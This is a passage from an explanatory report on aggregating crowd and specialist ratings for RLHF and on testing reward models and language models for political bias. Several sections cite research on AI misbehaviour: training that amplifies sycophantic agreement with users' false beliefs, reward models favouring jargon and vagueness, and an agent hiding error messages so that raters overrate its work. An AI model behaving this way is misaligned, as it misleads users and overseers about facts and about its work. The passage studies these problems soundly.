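Suppose that answers 2, 3 and 4 in the example repeat answer A's false claim about the law, all three crowd raters believe it, and the other votes stay the same. The majority now calls these three answers sound, so the specialists agree with it on only five of the eight answers and score 60%. The crowd raters score 70%, 80% and 80%, although they are right about no more than half the answers. On each of the three answers with the false claim, the crowd's votes now have a total weight of 3.62 and the specialists' votes 0.81, whereas a plain vote would have split three to two. Dawid–Skene gives each of these answers a 94% probability of being sound,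 and further rounds don't change the labels.

Known-answer items can break this circle. Suppose the developer checks answers 2 and 3 against the statute and sets both labels to "faulty". The specialists now score 80%, one crowd rater scores 50% and the other two score 60%. On answer 4, which nobody has checked, the specialists' total weight is 2.77 and the crowd's is 0.81, so the method gives the right label. Two checked answers were enough because they contained the same error as answer 4. Eight easy questions about when a president took office would have made the crowd look reliable and left answer 4 mislabeled.

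The checked items therefore have to resemble the rest of the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends a few tens to a hundred items whose answers are certain and whose format matches the other items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of checked items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater gives, so a rater who labels 400 answers would get 20. It also warns that raters may recognise checked items if the developer reuses a small pool.

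A weight estimated from twenty items is still imprecise. A specialist who gets 18 right has a weight of 2.20, and one more correct answer would raise it to 2.94. Adding the imaginary agreement and disagreement narrows the gap by changing the weights to 1.85 and 2.30. In simulations for *Cheaper and Better* (2015), every method of selecting workers did better with more known-answer items, because the estimates of the workers' reliability became less noisy.

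A single reliability score can also mislead when raters know different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a case with two kinds of items and two groups of workers, each expert on one kind and ignorant of the other. It proves that in this case Dawid–Skene's error rate falls far more slowly than a plain majority vote's. A pool of historians and trained text coders would be similar. The historians' good record on dates should not give them extra weight on loaded terms, so raters need separate weights for each kind of fault.

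### Why reliability weights silence minorities

The Dawid–Skene model counts disagreement with the consensus as evidence of error. This makes sense when raters are checking a claim about the law, but not when they are judging, for example, whether an answer is respectful enough toward immigrants.

Suppose a pool has a large majority group and a small minority group, and the two hold opposite views on 40% of the answers. Members of both groups are equally careful and misreport their own view 5% of the time. If the provisional labels follow the majority group's views, its members match them 95% of the time and get a weight of 2.94. Minority members match them only 59% of the time and get a weight of 0.36. The majority already had more votes, and each now counts about eight times as much as a minority vote. Known-answer items make this worse if the developer's staff wrote the answers and share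 the majority's view.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated disagreement between two groups of raters, using 150 raters, a fifth of them in the minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed about more items, Dawid–Skene and four other standard methods still recovered the majority's views accurately but lost more and more of the minority's. Estimates of the raters' competence also became less accurate, so a developer could mistake good raters who disagreed for poor ones.

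Even without reliability weights, the way a developer handles disagreement affects the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.229 for averaging the ratings, 0.158 for a majority vote, and 0.039 for using only unanimous items. The unanimous set was much smaller, which may partly explain its weaker result. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it doesn't keep anyone's view separate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording how strongly people felt, whereas Ali and colleagues see the results as evidence that preserving disagreement protects minority views. The lower toxicity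 is a reason to avoid a bare majority vote, but it doesn't show that the model treats any group's views more fairly.

### Separate labels, chosen juries and approval across groups

One alternative is to keep a separate label for each group. Ivey and colleagues' method works like Dawid–Skene but assumes one correct label per group, so it can discount careless raters without treating a whole group as careless. In their simulation it recovered both groups' views well, but small groups needed many ratings per item. Five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a group that made up 30% of the pool, but one that made up 10% needed more than 15. This is because a developer who picks five raters at random has a 59% chance of picking nobody from that smaller group.

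Results on real data were mixed. The separate labels helped models predict each group's judgments of politeness but not of offensiveness, where people's views were less closely tied to their demographic group. In Ali and colleagues' data, the agreement coefficient for toxicity was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so a single "conservative label" would hide most of the disagreement among conservatives. The developer also has to collect sensitive personal data, and if it trains a single model, it still has to decide how to combine the labels.

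Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets a developer decide openly whose ratings count and how much. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer chooses which people or groups sit on the jury, and in what proportions, and the jury's predicted votes determine the label.

How the jury's seats are divided among groups can reverse the result. Suppose 70% of liberal raters and 20% of conservative raters consider "invasion" a loaded term. In a pool that is 70% liberal and 30% conservative, 55% of raters call the term loaded, but on a jury with equal numbers from each side, only 45% do. The ratings don't show which proportions are right. A model also predicts the jurors' votes, so a poor prediction for a group with few raters may decide an item that no member of that group has seen.

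The developer could instead accept an answer only if most people in each group approve of it. This rule protects small groups from being outvoted and suits answers that explain a dispute without taking sides. Raters must judge each answer on its own, because a forced choice between two answers can't show whether both or neither were acceptable.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, collected such judgments from 20 Malaysians. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, many of them about culture, religion or regional identity. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each won approval from two or more of the three judges, and a system that kept only the top answer would have discarded the others. The judges approved 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The result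 therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that the additional answers had a consensus behind them.

Requiring every group's approval also gives each group a veto. If each of five groups has an independent 80% chance of approving a good answer, only 33% of good answers pass. Vague answers may pass more often than clear ones. A group can also veto a true statement because it dislikes its implications, so the developer should check facts separately rather than put them to this kind of vote.

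### Who has the standing to choose the weights

Under all three alternatives, somebody still has to define the groups and decide how much each should count. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right method depends on the raters' role. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have authority to settle a question because of whom they represent.

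Each role calls for different checks. If raters extend the developer's judgment, the developer can test them against its own answers and overrule them. If they provide evidence about facts, their expertise and agreement matter. If they have authority, testing them against the developer's answers or removing those who disagree defeats the purpose. Coyne recommends giving raters authority over political controversies, because the public has a stake in how a widely used model behaves. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a correct answer, but thinks the public should have a say in whether the model gives it. This is his most debatable case, because raters who voted for refusal would be withholding a fact that anyone can check.

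According to Coyne, a lone rater has no authority over anyone. A group might have some if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. Crowd raters usually sign up for paid work, so they are rarely such a sample, and companies seldom agree to be bound by what they decide. A company that says "our raters decided" while keeping the power to overrule them is shifting the blame for its own choices.

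Even with a random sample, a developer must decide which public it should represent. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported ethnic-based privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A developer would get three different labels for the same answer from a national pool, a Malay pool and an East Malaysian pool.

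A developer that can't assemble a representative pool may do better to write its own rule and publish it. The rule might be that a model should not adopt a user's charged term as its own description. Raters can then be right or wrong about whether answer A breaks the rule, so known-answer items and reliability weights become appropriate again. The rule is still a political choice, but outsiders can read and criticise it, and the company is plainly responsible for it.

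## Training a reward model on specialist and crowd labels

After combining the ratings, the developer trains a reward model on them, and that model scores answers no rater has read. A fault that raters overlook can therefore spread beyond the answers they rated, and the language model may end up producing it more often than before training.

### How an unseen fault earns a reward

Imagine a reward model that uses only two features of an answer:

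reward = a × polish + b × false claim

Polish is a number, and "false claim" is 1 if the answer says that federal law bars soldiers from the border and 0 if it doesn't. Training sets their weights, a and b, to the values that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters never notice the false claim, it doesn't affect their choices, so b ends up close to 0 and the claim doesn't lower an answer's score. If answers with the claim also tend to be more polished, they score higher on average because of a, even though no rater wanted the claim.

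Real reward models learn their own features from the text, and surface qualities are easy to learn. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which a language model, told to prefer longer answers, matched 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Reward models can also weight some features more heavily than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people on pairs of answers in which one had an added feature, and the models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did.

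The last stage of training magnifies any such bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens when a model agrees with a user's false belief. Their algebra applies to any fault that an answer either has or lacks. If a share p of the starting model's answers are faulty, the ideal result of training is

new share = p × M_faulty / (p × M_faulty + (1 − p) × M_sound)

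where M is the average of exp(reward / τ) over the faulty or the sound answers, and τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose that 20% of answers are faulty and each scores 1 point more than any sound answer. With τ at 1, the faulty share rises to 40%, and with τ at 0.5 it rises to 65%. If faulty and sound answers score the same, the share stays at 20%.

A few very high scores can affect training more than the average score does. Suppose every sound answer scores 1, while 90% of faulty answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Faulty answers average 0.4, so the reward model seems to penalise them. With τ at 5, training reduces their share slightly, to 19%. With τ at 1, their share rises to 37%, because the language model learns to produce more answers like the few that score 4.

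In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user often received different rewards, and the difference predicted whether agreement with false beliefs would rise or fall. They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that prevents a rise, a penalty on answers that agree with the user. A developer can apply this penalty only where the fault can be recognised, so if raters miss the fault, the developer needs another way to detect it.

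Wen and colleagues found further evidence that the reward is the cause. When they rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often than when the reward imitated human judgment.

Leaving out facts can also raise an answer's reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple theoretical cases in which a rater sees only a log of a software agent's work and the agent can hide its error messages. Training can favour hiding errors because the rater then overestimates how well the work went. An answer that leaves out earlier deployments to the border has the same advantage, since the rater sees nothing wrong with it.

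### How crowd labels dilute specialist labels

Specialists can supply the missing penalty if their labels carry enough weight. Suppose raters compare a sound answer to the border prompt with a slanted but more polished one. Specialists choose the sound answer 90% of the time, while crowd raters, swayed by the polish, choose it only 40% of the time. (These rates are invented.) If specialists supply 5% of the labels, the share of labels that favour the sound answer is

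0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.425

The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for who made each choice, so the reward model learns to rank the slanted answer higher. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would only reinforce that ranking.

The ranking reverses when specialists supply more than 20% of the labels, because 0.90s + 0.40(1 − s) then exceeds 0.5, where s is the specialists' share. The last column of the table assumes that the starting model writes sound and slanted answers equally often and that τ is 0.5.

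| Labels from specialists | Labels favouring the sound answer | Reward of sound answer minus slanted | Slanted answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 65% |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 22% |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 | 1% |

A developer that can't afford more specialists could count each of their labels k times. With 5% specialist labels, the two answers tie when

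0.05 × k × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.95 × (0.50 − 0.40)

which gives k = 4.75. Each specialist label must count more than 4.75 times as much as a crowd label before the sound answer comes out ahead. A tie is a low bar, though. For the reward model to expect 70% of choices to favour the sound answer, each specialist label would have to count 28.5 times.

Diluting specialist labels with crowd labels reverses the ranking only where crowd raters choose the sound answer less than half the time. If they chose it 60% of the time, it would receive 61.5% of the pooled labels, and the reward model would rank the answers correctly, though weakly. The developer's test with known-answer items shows which faults require specialist raters.

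The effect of specialist labels also depends on their share among similar comparisons rather than across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, each with one label, and 1,000 of them involve this kind of political fault. If the developer spreads 500 specialist labels evenly over the dataset, specialists judge 5% of the political comparisons. If it uses all 500 on the political ones, they judge half, and the pooled figure rises from 42.5% to 65% at no extra cost. The benefit in practice would probably be smaller, because the other 9,000 comparisons still train the reward model to give polished answers higher scores.

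The same averaging would apply if raters' judgments changed with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that the shift would survive aggregation. The paper proposes ways to test this but does not measure it.

### Ways to use scarce specialist labels

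**Weights in the loss.** The developer multiplies each comparison's −log P by a weight before averaging. This is easy to add to existing training and keeps all the data, but large weights make the result noisier. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted labels by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. With 500 specialist labels at a weight of 4.75 and 9,500 crowd labels at 1, the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 6,800 equally weighted ones. At a specialist weight of 28.5, they are equivalent to about 1,400, and any mistake or personal taste in a specialist label also counts 28.5 times as much as one in a crowd label.

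**A separate reward model for each domain.** Training a political reward model only on specialists' labels avoids dilution altogether, but it takes a lot of labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based and Llama-based models scored words about personal achievement and words about relationships differently. They needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to narrow this difference substantially. At the $46 per specialist comparison estimated earlier, that would cost $4.6 million. A political reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons might therefore keep many of the values of the language model it was built from.

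Separate models also score on different scales, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary (*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, 2026). The developer would have to adjust the scales so that the same τ didn't allow much more drift on politics than on cooking.

**Written criteria.** A specialist can write a list once of what a good answer to the border prompt must contain, such as a correct account of the 1878 law and a mention of earlier deployments. Crowd raters or an LLM judge can then check thousands of answers against it, and outsiders can inspect the criteria. The developer still has to test the judge, since LLM judges agreed with the crowd rather than the specialists in Jha's comparison. The list also covers only what the specialist thought of. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that removing one bias from a reward model can redirect training towards another. For example,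 a model no longer rewarded for omitting the deployments might mention them dismissively.

Five hundred specialist labels may be too few to change a reward model through training, but they are enough to test how often it picks the sound answer, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. General benchmarks can't replace this test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested 27 reward models for social stereotypes. Among those that ranked high on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, only three failed to prefer a coherent sentence to an irrelevant one, and those three also had the strongest preference for anti-stereotyped sentences. After fixing one fault in a reward model, a developer should therefore check for new ones. Even a developer that trains on specialist labels should keep some for testing.

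*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model who judged each answer. The model receives a description of the evaluator and its known errors during training, and a description of an ideal evaluator afterward. For example, the developer could describe one set of labels as coming from readers who miss legal errors and another as coming from lawyers. This would keep the crowd's labels useful without treating them as correct, provided the model learns what the descriptions mean.

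### A reliability weight for every comparison

Weights for whole groups of raters cannot single out a specialist's slip or a crowd rater's lucky guess. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, estimate a separate reliability weight w for each comparison during training. Their method extends direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. It assumes that

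P(label as observed) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m

where m measures how far the model agrees with the label, from −1 to 1. If the model gives a 10% probability to the answer that the rater chose, m is 2 × 0.10 − 1, or −0.8. The weight then determines what the model learns from the disagreement:

- With w = 1, the method trusts the label. P is 0.1, so the label is surprising and training pushes the model towards the rater's choice.
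- With w = 1/2, P is 0.5 whatever the model predicts, so the comparison teaches it nothing.
- With w = 0, the method treats the label as reversed. P is 0.9, and training pushes the model away from the rater's choice.

Training starts with every label's weight at 1. The method then lowers the weights of labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions, trains the model again and repeats these steps. A penalty on low weights keeps a label's weight at 1 if the label matches the model's prediction or conflicts with it only mildly.

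Luo and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where they knew which labels were wrong. With randomly reversed labels, its average error in estimating the true preferences was 0.381, compared with 0.632 for the ordinary method. But most of that improvement came from better estimates of the rewards' overall size. The error in their direction, which determines how answers rank, fell only from 0.383 to 0.378.

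In a harder simulation, which labels were reversed depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as a crowd's errors may depend on how polished the writing is. The method reduced the error in direction from 0.591 to 0.566. Training on fully correct labels gave 0.153, so the method removed only about 6% of the error that the reversed labels had added.

The second test trained a small language model on 19,852 real comparisons after randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels. A reward model judged the results against those of ordinary training on unreversed labels, where 50% would be a tie:

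| Labels reversed | Ordinary method | Luo and colleagues' method | PLC-DPO, a rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

These good results may have little to do with finding the wrong labels. The method lowered the weights of only about 30% of the reversed labels, and it also lowered the weights of 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO did equally well while spreading its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. Both also beat the ordinary method on data without reversed labels, so part of the benefit may come from training less aggressively on labels to which the model gives a low probability.

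The method could make the result in the border example worse. If 57.5% of the labels favour the slanted answer, the first round of training teaches the model to prefer it. The specialists' labels then contradict the model, so the method would lower their weights or reverse them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that errors tied to content can mislead the first round even when they are a minority, and that later rounds may not recover. A developer could try running the first round on specialist labels alone, so that the crowd's errors are the labels that contradict the model, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

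### Choosing which rater to ask

The developer can also prevent wrong labels by sending each comparison to someone able to judge it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this with four simulated raters, each reliable on different parts of a task. The raters compared short clips of a program learning either to make a simulated figure walk or to balance a pole on a cart. When the system chose a rater at random for each comparison, the program averaged a reward of 259 on walking and 396 on balancing. When the system always chose the most expert rater, the averages were 890 and 756.

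The walking result is clear even with only five runs per method, but the balancing scores varied so much that the gain is uncertain. The system also had access to each rater's true expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman note is impossible with people. Some comparisons fell outside every rater's expertise. In the same way, a lawyer and a trained text coder might both be poorly suited to judge a pair in which one answer misstates the law and the other uses a loaded term.

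In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues added costs and the option of asking nobody. In their main simulation, a system recommends conferences to a student and can give up a day's recommendation to ask one of three professors which type of paper is more relevant. A version that chose which professor to ask learned much more accurately than one that got a random professor. It also beat systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. That second test was hardly fair, because those systems could ask only the middle professor, who in the paper's example picks the better type of paper just 52% of the time even on the easiest comparison.

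The simulation shows why the most accurate rater isn't always the most informative. A rater who always picks the better answer reveals which of two answers is better but not by how much. If a less reliable rater picks the better answer 73% of the time on one pair and 95% on another, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the gap in the second pair is about three times as large. A developer could therefore learn from crowd labels even where specialists are available, as long as the crowd's errors are random.

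In a second simulation, the "raters" were COVID-19 tests that cost from $1.20 to $62, and the system had to find the best vaccine. It did so with few tests. A system that never tested anyone earned slightly more reward during the trial but didn't learn which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues say applying their approach to large neural networks would be a significant engineering challenge. They assume all raters want the same thing, and warn that biased estimates of reliability could lead a system to stop asking some groups.

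In 2024, the MultiPref team trained a model to predict which comparisons would benefit from a human label, and had a language model label the rest. The mixed labels produced a better reward model than labels from either source alone. The test used real labels, but it divided work between people and a language model, so it doesn't show whether a similar system could divide work between crowds and specialists.

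A common shortcut is to train several reward models and send specialists the comparisons on which the models disagree. This misses errors that the models share. If all the models learned from crowd raters who believed the false legal claim, they would agree and no specialist would see the answer. The developer should therefore also send specialists a random sample of political comparisons.

Most of the evidence for giving specialists more influence comes from simulation. Choosing raters by expertise has worked with simulated raters, and Luo and colleagues used labels they had reversed themselves. The dilution example is only a calculation. Huang and colleagues weighted real ratings, but only for general chatbot questions. A developer could test the idea more directly, and fairly cheaply, by training two reward models on the same political comparisons, one with crowd labels and one with specialist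 labels, and testing both on answers whose faults it has already checked.

### Political lean in reward models

Even perfectly accurate labels may not produce a politically neutral reward model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections of facts (everyday knowledge, science, Wikipedia entries and common misconceptions) and three sizes of the Pythia language model, and tested the 12 combinations on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

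The left lean varied by topic. It was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and both groups of reward models also preferred left-leaning statements on immigration. Both groups preferred right-leaning statements on taxes, and the models trained on facts also preferred them on the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training facts. It made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements shared stylistic features, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that used only three-word sequences reproduced the lean for one collection of facts but not for the other three.

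The lean may instead come from the language model that each reward model started as, though this is unproven. Christian and colleagues found that the values of ten leading reward models differed depending on which language model they started from. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. All 12 of Fulay and colleagues' combinations started from Pythia, so an association that Pythia had already learned could show up in every one. But Christian and colleagues did not measure left-right lean, and Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that language models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it.

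The test statements could also be responsible, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. On topics such as climate, one side's typical statement may also fit the scientific evidence better, and a reward model trained on facts could score it higher for that reason. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligned models will inevitably lean left, but the results on taxes and the death penalty make that general claim hard to defend.

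Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a different pattern by comparing seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. Two models, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, were in both studies, so the different results may partly reflect the different tests. Elle converts the scores into a percentage for each survey answer. A reward model that barely distinguishes the answers would give them nearly equal percentages, so it could appear to match the most divided group best. Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

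A developer can use two tests to separate some of these explanations. The first is to train reward models from two different starting models on the same specialist labels. If the political lean differs between them, more fact-checking by specialists is unlikely to remove it. The second is to have writers from both parties replace the test statements. If the lean then changes, the original statements may have been the cause.

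## Evaluating a model's answers to political questions

A reward model's political lean affects users only through the answers of the language model it trained, so developers also have to test those answers. Researchers and AI companies ask people which party an answer favours, ask people on opposing sides of an issue whether they approve of the answer, score it against written rules, or compare it with the answer to a matching prompt about the other side. Each of these four methods needs different raters, and an answer with a serious fault can score well on any of them.

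### Asking people which party an answer favours

In 2025 the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had ordinary Americans compare the answers two at a time, without knowing which models wrote them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people thought almost every model's answer leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

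The most convincing finding is that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant. If each group had only been seeing bias against itself, Democrats would have seen a Republican slant. Both groups were probably reacting to something in the answers.

A false claim that favours neither party does not register as slant in these ratings, and an accurate answer may seem slanted if the evidence supports one side. The researchers tried to limit this second problem by choosing topics that depend on values. A model can also score well by refusing to answer, since a refusal favours neither side. The companies have since replaced many of these models, so the ranking is out of date, but any developer could repeat the test with a balanced group of lay raters.

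### Approval from both sides

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for a more demanding standard, that a neutral answer to a question of values should win as much approval as possible from people who disagree, and equal approval from both sides. Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 American issues such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts. The questions range from neutral to strongly charged in either direction.

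Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a "balanced" answer, with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. There were 1,600 answers in total. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing its source. The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 1 means "strongly agree".

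| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |

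Stray and colleagues call their target "maximum equal approval" and find it in two steps. They first discard any answer that another one beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. From these they pick the answer with the smallest gap

|s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval. The averages in the table show why the first step is necessary. Grok's gap is only 0.01, the same as the balanced answer's, but both sides liked the balanced answer more, so Grok's drops out. Without that step, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

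The balanced answer ranked first on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type ranked first on more than three. Its approval was only about 0.06 lower on each side than that of answers telling people what they wanted to hear. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 percentage points. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

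A score of 0.68 is an average rating a little below "agree", not a 68% approval rate, and is a modest success. The results for single issues are imprecise because each type of answer received only about 186 ratings per issue, or roughly 93 from each side. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average has a margin of error of about 0.06, which is larger than many of the gaps that decided the winner. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable.

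For four of the five models, the liberal side gave the default answers more approval than the other side did, by 0.06 to 0.12. This gap probably comes from the content of those answers rather than from liberals liking AI more in general. In the other rows of the table, the two sides differed little in their approval of arguments for their own position, arguments for the opposing position and the balanced answer.

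Grok's small average gap is misleading because its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they had 43 models vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. Models that looked moderate overall often took strongly partisan positions on particular topics, and these positions cancelled out in the average. A developer should therefore report results by issue as well as an average.

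### When "biased" means "I disagree"

PARETO also tested what people mean when they call an answer biased. Participants rated each answer on five statements, including "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response is biased against my view", and on two about whether they trusted the AI and would use it. All the ratings were correlated. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure one thing, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval.

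The correlations alone don't establish whether the five statements about an answer measure the same thing. Participants rated all five on one screen, which encourages similar ratings. The statement about bias correlated least with the rest, which the researchers attribute to its reversed wording, but it may also have measured something separate.

How participants used the word "fair" is better evidence. They found an argument written entirely for their own side about as fair as the balanced answer, and if anything slightly fairer. If they had judged fairness by how an answer treats both sides, they would have rated the one-sided argument lower. A developer that asks lay raters whether an answer is biased may therefore learn mainly whether they like it. That is useful to know, but the developer should report it as a measure of approval.

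Approval is also weak evidence of truth. The researchers chose issues that depend on values and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing. They expect that seeking equal approval would make models more accurate, because people would reject misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this. Misleading arguments for a rater's own side are a more serious problem, and neither side would object to an error that both believe. On a question of fact, the balanced format could make matters worse by giving a false claim as much space as a true one.

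### Scoring each answer against written rules

OpenAI's test has one of the company's models score each answer for five kinds of bias, using written rules instead of public ratings. A poor score comes with a reason that a developer can act on, which an approval rating does not provide. The scorer needs training in the rules but does not have to be representative of any group of people.

Each answer is scored separately, so the scores can miss differences in how a model treats the two sides. A model might add three caveats to every conservative argument and none to liberal ones without breaking any rule. OpenAI's comparison of average scores across liberal and conservative wordings would show whether one group of answers breaks the rules more often, but not differences that break no rule.

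Stray and colleagues say that the political tests OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta run on their own models leave out human ratings and do not rigorously define terms such as "balance". They also call these tests proprietary, which is only partly fair because Anthropic has published the dataset for its test and other researchers have run the test.

### Comparing answers to paired prompts

Anthropic's test gives a model the same kind of request on behalf of opposing sides and checks whether it treats both alike, by helping both or declining both. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the test on several companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%.

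Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, also built their own test. It pairs each of 50 left-coded subjects with a right-coded one, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, or gun control with Second Amendment rights. The model has to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in response to five forms of request, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. An LLM judge checks the answers for 38 techniques of slanting a text, grouped into seven categories. The examples here are invented.

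| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Gives the cost of sending soldiers to the border but not the results |
| Framing and emphasis | Spends three paragraphs on security and one on asylum |
| Linguistic manipulation | Officials "claim", while activists "point out" |
| Agency and causality | "Migrants attacked guards", but "a migrant got hurt" |
| Sourcing and authority | Quotes four experts against the deployment and none for it |
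| Rhetorical deflection | Answers criticism of one party by bringing up the other party's record |
| Epistemic double standards | Demands proof that deployments work but accepts without proof that they fail |

Trained coders can mark several of these faults in single sentences, as the BABE students did with biased words. Others show up only when the answers for each side are compared, because a caveat is a fault only if the other side's answer lacks one.

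The judge produces two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it reads both answers in a pair and rates whether their framing differs often, slightly or not at all. For Helpfulness Consistency, it reads each answer alone and rates it as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. Both scores are averages, expressed as percentages.

A model can score well on either sentiment or helpfulness alone and still handle political requests badly. A model that hedges or declines every political request gives matching answers that help nobody. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, came close to this, with 48.6% for sentiment and 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that readily argues for whatever the prompt suggests is helpful, but its framing may differ between the sides. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 82.9% for helpfulness and 31.1% for sentiment.

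Anthropic adds an instruction to every conversation on its website telling Claude to be even-handed. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 this instruction, its sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. A developer that measured only sentiment would have missed the drop in helpfulness.

The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading because the score doesn't compare the two sides. A model that helps fully with every left-wing request and only partly with every right-wing one scores 75%, the same as a model that helps fully with half of each side's requests and partly with the other half. A developer should also report the difference between the two sides' scores.

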